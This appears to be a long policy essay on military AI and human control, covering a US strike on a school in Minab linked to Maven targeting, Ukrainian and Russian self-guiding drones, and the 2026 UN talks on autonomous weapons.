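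Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Baker reports that American forces struck 6,000 targets in the first three weeks, and Shoker and Dorsey report more than 13,000 in 38 days. If the forces struck 5,000 of these in the first four days, they struck only 1,000 in the next seventeen days and about 7,000 in the seventeen after that. It seems more likely that some reports count targets proposed and others count targets hit.

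Part of the disagreement is about words. Suppose a planner asks for all the Revolutionary Guard's naval sites near Minab, and a language model writes the database query and summarises the results. It would be accurate to say that the model detected nothing, and also that it produced a list of targets and, if it put the most important sites first, ranked them. Even a model that made no mistakes would have listed the school, because it was labelled a base in the database.

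Manson's figures, if right, also weaken Baker's claim that the language model "was never what mattered". Baker blames the strike on compressed time, and a model that lets staff process five times as many targets a day would be part of that explanation, even if it only summarises documents.

### What the law requires

Woodcock and Dorsey, like Baker, think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI mistook a school for a base. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. For this rule, the two lawyers cite the 1977 protocol, which the United States has not ratified, and the Pentagon's own law of war manual. Verification needs moments when somebody can stop and doubt. In their view, legal assessment happens in these moments, which military planners treat as inefficient.

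Their argument about Minab depends mainly on what commanders knew or should have known, because that determines whether an attack was reasonable. They argue that commanders should have known of the danger because of the analysts' warnings, and that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard" rather than a genuine accident.

It is hard to say whose knowledge counts. One analyst knew about this site in 2019, and according to the former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, senior people there knew that the records in general were going out of date. Nothing public yet shows that the officer who approved the strike knew either of these things. Knowing about the general problem may be enough for blame, since anyone who knows that many entries are out of date has a reason to get current information before firing. If commanders did bypass specific warnings, the case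 against them would be much stronger.

Woodcock and Dorsey also fear that speed will change the standard itself. If every headquarters plans at this pace, a check that takes an hour may stop seeming feasible. Shoker and Dorsey point out that technology can also raise the standard by making more precautions possible. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. A commander with this tool will find it hard to argue that there was no time to use it.

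In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

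### The case for speed

Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. He described Maven as a single screen shared by everyone from the White House to deployed forces. Speed has serious military value because a launcher that survives the first day can fire at American troops or a city on the second, and crews can drive it away while a headquarters is still comparing databases. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions to strike.

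The school had stood in the same place for years, and Central Command could have checked it at any time before the war. Speed matters most for mobile targets, and even a plan to hit a thousand buildings at once leaves months to check them. Minab was rushed because of when the government ordered the attack and because the target list had not been maintained earlier.

Faster software could also give people more time to check targets. If Maven saves an analyst an hour of copying between systems, the analyst could spend part of that hour finding out what a building is now used for. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection says it developed an AI assistant and a layer for Maven that shows the civilian surroundings of a target. It reports that these cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that faster validation isn't necessarily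 accurate, and ask why the military wasn't already using the tools if they work. The centre's staff, who were best placed to act on a warning, also fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025, as the tools arrived.

Baker wants people to have room for judgment, but a program could have done this particular check by comparing every address on the target list with public maps and lists of schools. This would take very little time, and the program would check the nine-hundredth address the same way as the first. It would miss a school that appeared on no map and flag some buildings that were no longer schools, so somebody would need the time and authority to look into each alert.

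In July members of both parties proposed a law that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The rule might not have saved the school. The building was labelled as military in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database before anyone gave that label to Maven, so lawyers could argue that no AI had generated the target. And a commander who did look for a non-AI source could have checked the same database and found the building listed as a base.

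## Drone pilots and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school were at a headquarters, working through a long list of targets. In Ukraine, a few people in a cellar near the front can fly a small drone into a target and watch the explosion through another drone's camera. Their usual weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, defines as a small, cheap, short-range aircraft that someone pilots through live video from on board. Most armed FPV drones fly only once. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

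### A team and its drones

The pilot wears goggles that show video from a camera in the drone's nose. Because this camera points forward, a navigator beside him follows the flight on a map, and often on video from a surveillance drone higher up, and tells him where to turn. A technician connects the battery, attaches the explosive and checks the radio. *How Suicide Drones Transformed the Front Lines in Ukraine* (Chivers, 2025) describes a team that also had a leader, and whose pilot had only minutes of battery left. Reaper crews could follow a car for hours, but an FPV pilot can't, so the team has to do much of the deciding about what the target is earlier, using the surveillance drone's video.

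Travelling to and from the front is also dangerous. Asia Times describes a driver from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade loading a pickup with drones and explosives after midnight to drive to the front. The pickup had a jammer to ward off Russian drones. A team that The Washington Times (2026) visited spent days in position, then rode out with rifles pointing through the truck's windows.

A radio-controlled drone is easiest to jam when it is close to its target. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 10,000 times as strong as the commands. The pilot's video also tends to break up as the drone descends, because trees and hills block the signal to the pilot's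 antenna.

One remedy is to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre that unwinds as it flies. Dooley (2026), in *How Fiber Optic Drones Are Transforming the War on Ukraine*, calls these drones unjammable and almost impossible to detect. He faced these drones while helping to evacuate civilians around Kharkiv. Another remedy is to let software steer the drone for the last part of the flight.

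Crews and engineers also rebuild drones close to where they use them. UNITED24 Media's *How Foreign Volunteers Are Helping Ukrainians Win the Drone War* reports from a workshop of the 25th Brigade, where a 19-year-old Irishman runs ten 3D printers that make parts for carrying explosives. One engineer there can assemble 40 drones in a day. The engineers would not give details of their modifications. The outlet is part of a Ukrainian government initiative.

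A Ukrainian pilot who loses two drones to jamming can complain to the person who built them. The US Navy bought Aegis in nearly the opposite way, and its future operators saw little of the system until the end of the process. But the pilots' quick feedback is mostly about whether the drone reached its target. A pilot may never learn who was in the building the drone hit, and so can't raise that with the builder.

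### Who has studied them

Anthropologists and sociologists appear to have published very little fieldwork with Ukrainian drone crews, and nothing comparable to Cullen's thesis on the Reaper. Most of what outsiders know comes from reporters. Chivers worked at the front and in drone workshops, and reviewed footage of thousands of attacks. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *New frontline report from David Kirichenko* (2026) introduces the work of a journalist who embedded with a drone unit of the 110th Brigade and describes soldiers fighting through screens. Reporters are good at showing what a mission is like, but they rarely stay long enough to find out how often crews disagree about a target or what happens on days when nothing works.

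The closest academic research is about the people who make the drones. For *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, Zarembo and Csernatoni (2024) compiled a database of companies and non-profit groups building drones in Ukraine and mapped the ties between them using social-network analysis. They describe how civil society took on security work usually expected of the state. Their method can show how makers are connected to other organisations, but not how pilots use the drones.

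In *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, the anthropologist Taras Fedirko (2026) argues that Ukraine and Britain have turned to drones largely because their governments cannot, or will not, mobilise the people and industry that their ambitions require. The piece is a newspaper article and presents no fieldwork. His explanation only partly fits the drivers, printers and technicians, since drones also need a good deal of labour, though technicians in workshops are safer than soldiers in trenches.

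Designers have sometimes imagined different users. *HADRON* (2024) proposes a way for untrained people to control military drones. One such user is a lone soldier on foot, who would give the drone spoken commands and hear an alert when it detects a target. This would free his hands and reduce the mental effort of flying. The Ukrainian teams in these reports divide that effort between several trained people, and their more urgent problem is staying connected to the drone.

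### After the pilot presses the button

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, describes an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village in the Kharkiv region. A surveillance drone had spotted a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. One pilot attacked with two ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. Another pilot, called Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, then tried a different model, the Bumblebee. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, runs the company that makes it.

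Lipa selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. The two men lost contact with the drone as it approached, but it kept correcting its course and speed and hit the building. Another drone's video confirmed the hit, but nobody knew whether it had hit any soldiers. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

Software for this kind of final guidance typically stores the appearance of whatever the pilot has marked. In each new frame of video, it finds the patch that matches best, measures how far that patch is from where it should be in the picture, and steers to correct the difference. It doesn't need to classify the object, for example as a warehouse. Smoke or a similar object nearby can make it lose the target, and if the link has been lost, the pilot can't call the drone back.

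A drone that finds its own target needs software that can recognise categories of object, as Maven's does, and then select an object to attack. Lipa chose a particular building shortly before the drone hit it. With a self-targeting drone, people choose a category and an area before launch, and the software selects the particular object.

| Type of drone | Who picks the object | If the link fails |
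|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | The pilot, who can change his mind until impact | The attack usually fails |
| Piloted through optical fibre | The pilot, as above | Jamming has no effect, but a broken fibre ends the attack |
| Piloted, with final guidance | The pilot, shortly before impact | The software continues towards the marked object |
| Programmed with coordinates | A planner, before launch | It needs no link |
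| Self-targeting | The software, within a category and area that people have set | It needs no link |

Ukrainian officers say they do not use the last type. Major Danylo Polozhukho says that his regiment's drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last metres, but that an operator always takes part in selecting the target, according to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a summary of articles in New Scientist and Ars Technica.

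There have been exceptions. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, describes a test in about 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in which ten quadcopters flew to a set area and searched for targets with no connection to an operator. His team then sent ordinary drones to check the result, which he summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Neither he nor the army has released any video. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister at the time and has recently been removed, also said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026).

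### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that Ukrainian investigators had concluded nobody was piloting it.

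Debris from this attack and others in the city contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The drones had no antennas. Officials said they could read the minicomputer's contents because the data was unencrypted. They found pictures of the terrain, which let the drone check its position against landmarks, and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

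The investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and select its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, once it got close. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. Nobody has published an explanation. The software may not have recognised the building, or may have recognised it too late for the drone to turn.

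### How much the wreckage proves

The missing antennas rule out a pilot on a radio link, but they don't prove that the drone could choose a target. It might have been following a fixed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The computer doesn't prove it either, since a drone could use one only to navigate. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone that just flies to coordinates doesn't need a list of target types. But outsiders know about the code only from Ukrainian officials and the experts they worked with. The modules that New York Times reporters photographed and Nvidia identified came from two other drones that had failed to explode.

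Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and Russia has not acknowledged the strike. But the officials did not claim that the drone had searched for people to attack, although that claim would have been more effective propaganda.

Even if the investigators are right about everything, the three deaths may have had little to do with the software's choice of target. The drone crashed on the way, perhaps before it had detected a propane tank, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. The findings show that Russia was sending self-targeting weapons into a city, but not that such a weapon mistook a person for a target.

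Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Others dropped some of her qualifications. Moffett (2026), for example, in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians by any country.

Without Bondar's qualifications, there are several earlier candidates. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) names Libya in March 2020 as the first known case, when government forces used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that, according to a UN report, could attack without a data connection to their operator. That describes the drones' programming and doesn't by itself establish that one killed anybody. If Kokhanovskyi's account is accurate, his quadcopters did kill. If Hawley is right about the F-18 over Iraq in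 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode killed an American pilot whom nobody had decided to attack.

### What Weber and Suchman argued

Ten years before the strike, Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman's *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) criticised official forecasts of such weapons. Their main example was the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, which sets out a "technological vision for the next 25 years" and includes a fictional operation to show possible future capabilities. Weber and Suchman argued that documents like this make it hard to tell what exists from what is promised. They quote a sentence that describes research as "advancing" from automatic systems under human control towards autonomous ones that decide and react by themselves. The present tense makes a hope sound like an observation, and the sentence leaves out the decision to fund the research. Weber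 and Suchman wanted readers to see automation as something that people were doing and could stop.

They also thought that key barriers to machine autonomy remained. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), for example, Suchman called it "unfounded" to suppose that machines could reliably identify legitimate targets, except for certain nonhuman targets with very specific signatures, such as incoming missiles.

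They also traced the word "autonomy" through cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback in machines and animals, and through behaviour-based robotics, whose robots react to their surroundings without a detailed internal plan. Both fields challenged the old picture of a self-contained individual who thinks before acting, but in Weber and Suchman's view both built parts of that picture back into their machines. The two scholars proposed instead that autonomy belongs to a particular arrangement of people and machines. On this view, a self-guiding weapon still depends on people's choices about targets, data and where to use it.

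Officials also sometimes understated how autonomous a weapon was. Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, which introduces a draft of the chapter, quotes a report about a test off California in which an American anti-ship missile cut contact with its operators halfway and selected which of three ships to hit. The Pentagon called the missile only semi-autonomous. So a weapon that selected its own target, at least among ships on an open sea, already existed when Weber and Suchman were writing.

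### The barriers that have fallen

A computer small and cheap enough to throw away can now recognise ordinary objects in live video. One example is a propane tank at a petrol station, which has no radar signature like a missile's and stands among pumps, cars and walls. Suchman's exception for nonhuman targets therefore now covers a large share of what armies attack.

International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, another Russian drone with a Jetson Orin, which navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. It can therefore rely less on satellite signals, which Ukraine jams. By June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence had reported that the V2U was searching for and selecting its own targets in the Sumy region, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025).

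One cheap experimental drone failed to avoid a wall in Zaporizhzhia, but this is not good evidence of a lasting limit on self-guiding drones. Driverless cars routinely avoid walls, and the drone's makers can probably fix the problem.

The Roadmap was right about the direction, and the change came sooner than the 25 years it allowed. This doesn't answer Weber and Suchman's complaint, which was that the document described 2013 poorly. But readers who took the complaint as a reason to expect slow progress were wrong, and some scholars were slow to adjust. The introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 book with a chapter by Suchman, describes fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" as largely a conceptual possibility. That is true if a weapon isn't "completely" beyond control when a person sets the category of target and the area, but weapons that select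 their targets after launch already exist. In Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar similarly notes that the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

The cases from Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut did not test whether a drone can tell a combatant from a civilian. The Russian drone was searching for tanks of gas, and Kokhanovskyi's drones attacked whatever they found in an area where he expected only enemies. Software can learn to detect a person, and perhaps a uniform or a rifle, but no published trial from this war shows how well it distinguishes combatants from everyone else.

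Pilots are an imperfect standard for judging self-guiding drones. The Institute for the Study of War collected examples of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. By the institute's definition of FPV, each drone had a pilot watching live video. The examples are illustrative and don't establish how often such strikes occur, but they show that a person with a clear view may still attack civilians.

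### What people still chose

The Zaporizhzhia attack supports Weber and Suchman's claim about dependence on people. Somebody decided that propane tanks were worth attacking. Somebody also prepared the training examples, probably in a simulator, since Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Others loaded the terrain pictures, picked the petrol station and launched an experimental weapon at a city with people in the streets.

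Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. If so, the crime lay in the instruction, and perfect steering by the drone would not have prevented it. Local air-defence officers say Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations and at military recruitment centres, but they don't know why.

Some experts argue that weapons should have AI because a shell has no information about who is beneath it. Engineers who can train a computer to recognise a propane tank can also train it to recognise a person, and they could program the drone to turn away when it detects one. Whether to include this safeguard was also a design choice, and nothing the investigators have described suggests that anyone included it.

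*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons but ends up close to Weber and Suchman on this point. It argues that critics misunderstand the law and overlook how armed forces develop and deploy these systems. If a commander sends a weapon that can't recognise civilians only to places where there are none, the commander has made the distinction for it. This is a serious reply to anyone who would condemn a weapon for its software alone, but it depends heavily on the commander's knowledge of the place.

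Weber and Suchman's claim is arguably true of any weapon, since a landmine also depends on whoever buried it. The claim would fail only if software began to choose its own categories and areas. Until then, it can't be used to distinguish a well-controlled weapon from a reckless one. It is useful in practice because it gives investigators a reason to look beyond the wreckage for the training data and the mission file, which turned out to be the most informative things on board in this case.

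The people who make these choices may also not know what the drone will do as a result. An executive of Israel Aerospace Industries told a trade fair in 2014 that if the operator of its self-guiding drone wasn't clear about the logic, "it can even surprise you". A drone has more chances to surprise its operator when it searches a larger area or searches for longer. At the petrol station, the software had at most a few objects to choose between. Near Bakhmut, in Kokhanovskyi's account, it could attack anything it found in the zone, which would have included a farmer who had stayed behind to look after his animals.

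## The dispute over human control at the United Nations

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been discussing weapons that select their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Much of the argument has been about "meaningful human control", a requirement that the British campaign group Article 36 put forward in 2013.

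Campaigners chose the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" to rule out the idea that any human oversight is enough. In 2015 two American security analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, described what the phrase was beginning to mean. In their account, operators should make conscious, informed decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure that an attack is lawful. The weapon's makers should also have tested it, and the operators should have been properly trained to use it.

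By that standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop but did not have meaningful control, because they lacked the necessary information and training.

### Suchman's briefing

Suchman spoke at the third of the Geneva meetings, on 12 April 2016. Her briefing paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), starts from the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians, which requires situational awareness. Her definition of the term, taken from an American Army publication, includes the political, cultural, economic and demographic sides of a situation, so it requires much more than Endsley's did.

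Nobody can fully specify this awareness in advance. A rule may tell a soldier how to respond to an imminent threat, but he has to judge on the spot whether the man in front of him is one. Suchman had made the same argument about the photocopier's instructions, and she again thinks that an open rule is useful if the person applying it is competent. In her account, a machine can direct itself only if its designers have unambiguously specified the conditions for each action. The law gives them no definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition program, since the 1977 protocol essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. She calls this problem unsolved at best and thinks it is unsolvable. She concludes that weapons that select human targets violate the law and that states should prohibit them.

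Suchman excludes from her argument defensive weapons that react to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device. The Patriot missile system was this kind of defence, but in 2003 it twice reported missiles that did not exist.

### Whether the weapon has to make the distinction

The law requires the attacker, not the weapon, to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so gunners may lawfully shell a position where they know there are only enemy soldiers. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar point in the 2026 talks, saying that people must control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

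Suchman considers the possibility of a place where any human body is a legitimate target, and replies in a footnote that war is moving away from such places. This was true of Afghanistan, but much less so of the front in Ukraine, where uniformed armies face each other across ground that most civilians have left. Even there, a soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or when a wound puts him out of action, and a drone that attacked every human shape would still kill him.

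How much an attacker has to understand also depends on the target. A warship is always a military object, but a bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon detects it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people and restricting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

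These two rules would achieve most of what Suchman wanted without relying on her claim about what machines can never do. The second would have ruled out programming a drone to look for propane tanks at a petrol station, as investigators believe Russia did in Zaporizhzhia. The draft that states were discussing that summer contained neither rule.

### Whether soldiers meet the standard

Suchman acknowledges that soldiers find it increasingly hard to identify lawful targets. Fighters often wear no uniform, networks carry more information but also more noise, and automation leaves less time to think. Several of the Americans watching the road in Uruzgan mistook frightened travellers for a Taliban force, despite having ordinary human common sense.

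A lawful attack does not require everything in Suchman's definition. If it did, few soldiers could ever make one. As Singapore's delegate said in 2026, the legal test is what the attacker could anticipate, and perfect prediction is not required. But if soldiers only have to meet a reasonable standard, it is hard to see why a machine that met it more often than they did should be rejected for falling short of Suchman's definition.

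Suchman also makes an argument about responsibility that would hold even if machines were more accurate than people. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on one civilian car in 100, and a machine on one in 200. The machine saves lives, but nobody can court-martial it for its mistakes. This is a good reason to make a particular commander answerable for it before anyone switches it on. It is a weaker reason to keep a person at the trigger, because human decisions often go unpunished too. For example, nobody was disciplined for either of the Patriot shootdowns.

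### Machines that learn

Suchman's premise about unambiguous rules is now her weakest, because it applies to the expert systems she criticised in the 1980s but not to models that learn from examples.

Suchman wrote in a footnote that machine learning still depended on specified data formats and not on "open-ended horizons of input". This is true, but a video format doesn't specify whom to shoot, and human eyes are also limited to a narrow band of light. Current models can apply a vague instruction to a situation their makers never described. Suchman also wrote that human-level discrimination with adequate common sense appeared to be "computationally intractable". Recent progress gives little support to the idea that this is a general limit.

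She put the burden of proof on those who say machines can tell lawful human targets from unlawful ones, and pointed out that enemies work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Her demand for evidence is still reasonable, since no trial published from Ukraine has shown that machines can make this distinction.

Suchman thought that the trials needed to establish reliability were impossible with deadly weapons, because they would have to be both repeated and realistic. Engineers could partly solve this problem by having the software monitor real operations and record whom it would have attacked, while people made the actual decisions. Investigators would then have to find out who the recorded targets were, and armed forces have rarely done this well even for the people they did attack.

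### How long control has to last

The most common objection from governments with advanced weapons is that a control requirement would forbid useful defences. During the last week of expert talks, which began on 31 August 2026, Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to mean constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. An air-defence crew with a few seconds' warning could not meaningfully intervene.

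Norway's delegate said the wording did not require constant control, but did require that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one during an attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack trucks on a road that only the army uses, and twenty minutes later refugees start driving along it. If his judgment before launch is enough, he has complied, but under Norway's reading he would also have to be able to call the drone back.

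Armies often want self-guiding drones because jamming cuts the link to the operator, but without that link the drones cannot be recalled. A time limit can partly make up for this by reducing the area a drone can reach and leaving less time for the commander's knowledge of the place to go out of date. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 30 kilometres in half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. In three minutes it can reach about 28 square kilometres. The draft included limits on duration and area among its measures of control but gave no figures.

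An interceptor flies for only seconds, so people must exercise nearly all their control over it before launch. Singapore's objection therefore holds against a rule requiring constant human supervision, but most supporters of human control had already dropped that demand.

Critics also call the term vague. In 2025 the chair of the talks was still asking whether people had to exercise control while a weapon selected its target or could do so earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. But the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise, and American officials say they chose "appropriate" because the right level varies with the weapon and the mission. The law of war already uses similarly imprecise words, such as "feasible". Governments mainly disagree about whether each may decide for itself how much control is enough.

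### Control spread over people and machines

The sociologist Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, who has written with Suchman about machine autonomy, argue that control over a weapon is spread across people and machines, so one operator's approval does little to establish human control. The Uruzgan strike supports their argument, because the ground commander who approved it relied on other people's descriptions of a video he couldn't see.

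Governments that want looser rules can use a similar argument. Britain's delegate told the Geneva talks that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary, and warned against focusing on one point in a weapon's life cycle. Israel's delegate said that people may exercise judgment through a system's design, its settings and the planning of a mission. Both statements are accurate descriptions, but if everyone from the programmer to the general shares control, each of them can say that someone else should have stopped the attack. Nigeria's delegate accepted indirect control on condition that it did not become "nominal or ineffective". To prevent that, a treaty would have to assign particular duties to particular people, such as checking the target list or setting the time limit.

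In 2022 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published a report on the interfaces of autonomous weapons, which treated a good interface as a help to human control but not a guarantee of it. A display can show operators what the weapon has detected and let them intervene, but it can't replace training or make an unpredictable system predictable. A climb indicator might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but a clearer missile symbol on a Patriot screen would have made the computer's mistake more convincing.

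By 2025 Suchman wanted to extend human control beyond the operator, to democratic decisions about whether and how to wage war. The Geneva drafts leave out these decisions. An officer in Gaza could have had perfect control over each bomb and still have followed an order that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter. But diplomats can't put much of Suchman's proposal into a treaty on weapons, and voters sometimes support wars that kill many civilians. The proposal also offers little protection from governments that don't answer to voters.

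### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who work at Australian universities and the research organisation RAND Australia, object to meaningful human control from a technologist's perspective. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they say they think the concept assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command".

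Hepworth and colleagues want people to direct capable machines in a way modelled on mission command, which many Western armies officially practise. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and describes the result he wants. Subordinates then decide how to achieve it, and they may depart from the details of the plan if events require it. Applying this approach to machines would let one person direct many robots, and the robots could keep working when communications fail.

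Hepworth and colleagues describe human control too narrowly, since neither Horowitz and Scharre's definition nor the ICRC's position requires anyone to steer a weapon continuously. Mission command also depends on qualities that a machine may lack. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for a massacre. Mutual trust and shared understanding are part of mission command in the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, and they answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles.

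Here too, as Suchman pointed out, a vague order works only if the recipient can fill in what it leaves out. Machines have become much better at this since 2016, so a commander could test whether a machine understands his intent before relying on it. He would still be responsible if it misunderstood him.

### Rules made by use

A treaty may also come too late to set the standard for human control. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations, argued in 2018 that norms can form without public debate as armed forces develop and use weapons. The procedures that soldiers come to regard as normal may then contradict principles that their governments still proclaim. Bode and Watts later made the same argument about air defence.

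Some of what diplomats said in 2026 fits the theory. Panama's delegate recalled that governments had created the expert group as a preventive measure and noted that armed forces were now using the weapons. Singapore based its argument about what the text should allow on the needs of air defence. But practice can also support stricter rules. The ICRC defended limits on area and duration partly by arguing that armed forces already apply them.

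It is harder to show that using the weapons changed any government's mind. The United States told the talks in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that the law of war does not require "human control" as such, so the later spread of self-guiding drones in Ukraine can't explain its position. Bode and Huelss's theory would be more convincing if someone could name governments that demanded close human control, bought autonomous weapons and then asked for less control.

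### Where to put the word "human"

The word "meaningful" disappeared from the main drafts before 2026. By December 2025 the experts were using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the July 2026 draft required "human judgement and control". In the last week the chair proposed "control and human judgment".

Israel's delegate welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control. Pakistan's delegate objected that if "human" described only "judgment", readers might think a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The difference may be small in practice, because even when software stops a drone at the edge of a zone, a person has set that boundary.

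Pakistan identified a more important disagreement, about whether the duty is to take care or to have the capacity to stop the weapon. A commander who studies the available information and honestly expects a lawful attack has taken care, but he may still be unable to stop the weapon when he turns out to be wrong. In March the American delegation had rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

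### The talks and American policy in late 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but the chair stopped the clock that evening and they finished in the early hours of the next day. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

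In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The experts removed references to design and development, ethics, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These last requirements partly survived, since the chair said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

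The report defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, not by what its makers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the definition covers a weapon if people choose only a category of targets and the system determines which objects to attack. On this reading, it would cover the drone that investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, and probably a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The case is different if people have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on control creates no new legal standard.

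In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. In October, 163 states had backed such negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of control.

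In May, American policy was still based on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing, legal review and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it without the agreement of other states at the UN talks in Geneva. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon opposed contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Under such a contract, the law's requirements for human control would matter a great deal, and the United States has long maintained that human control is not a separate legal requirement.

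Even a binding treaty based on the September definition would leave out much of the military software now in use, because it would cover only weapons that can act without human intervention. The treaty would not cover Lavender, for example, as long as an officer approved each name, even if the approval took only 20 seconds.
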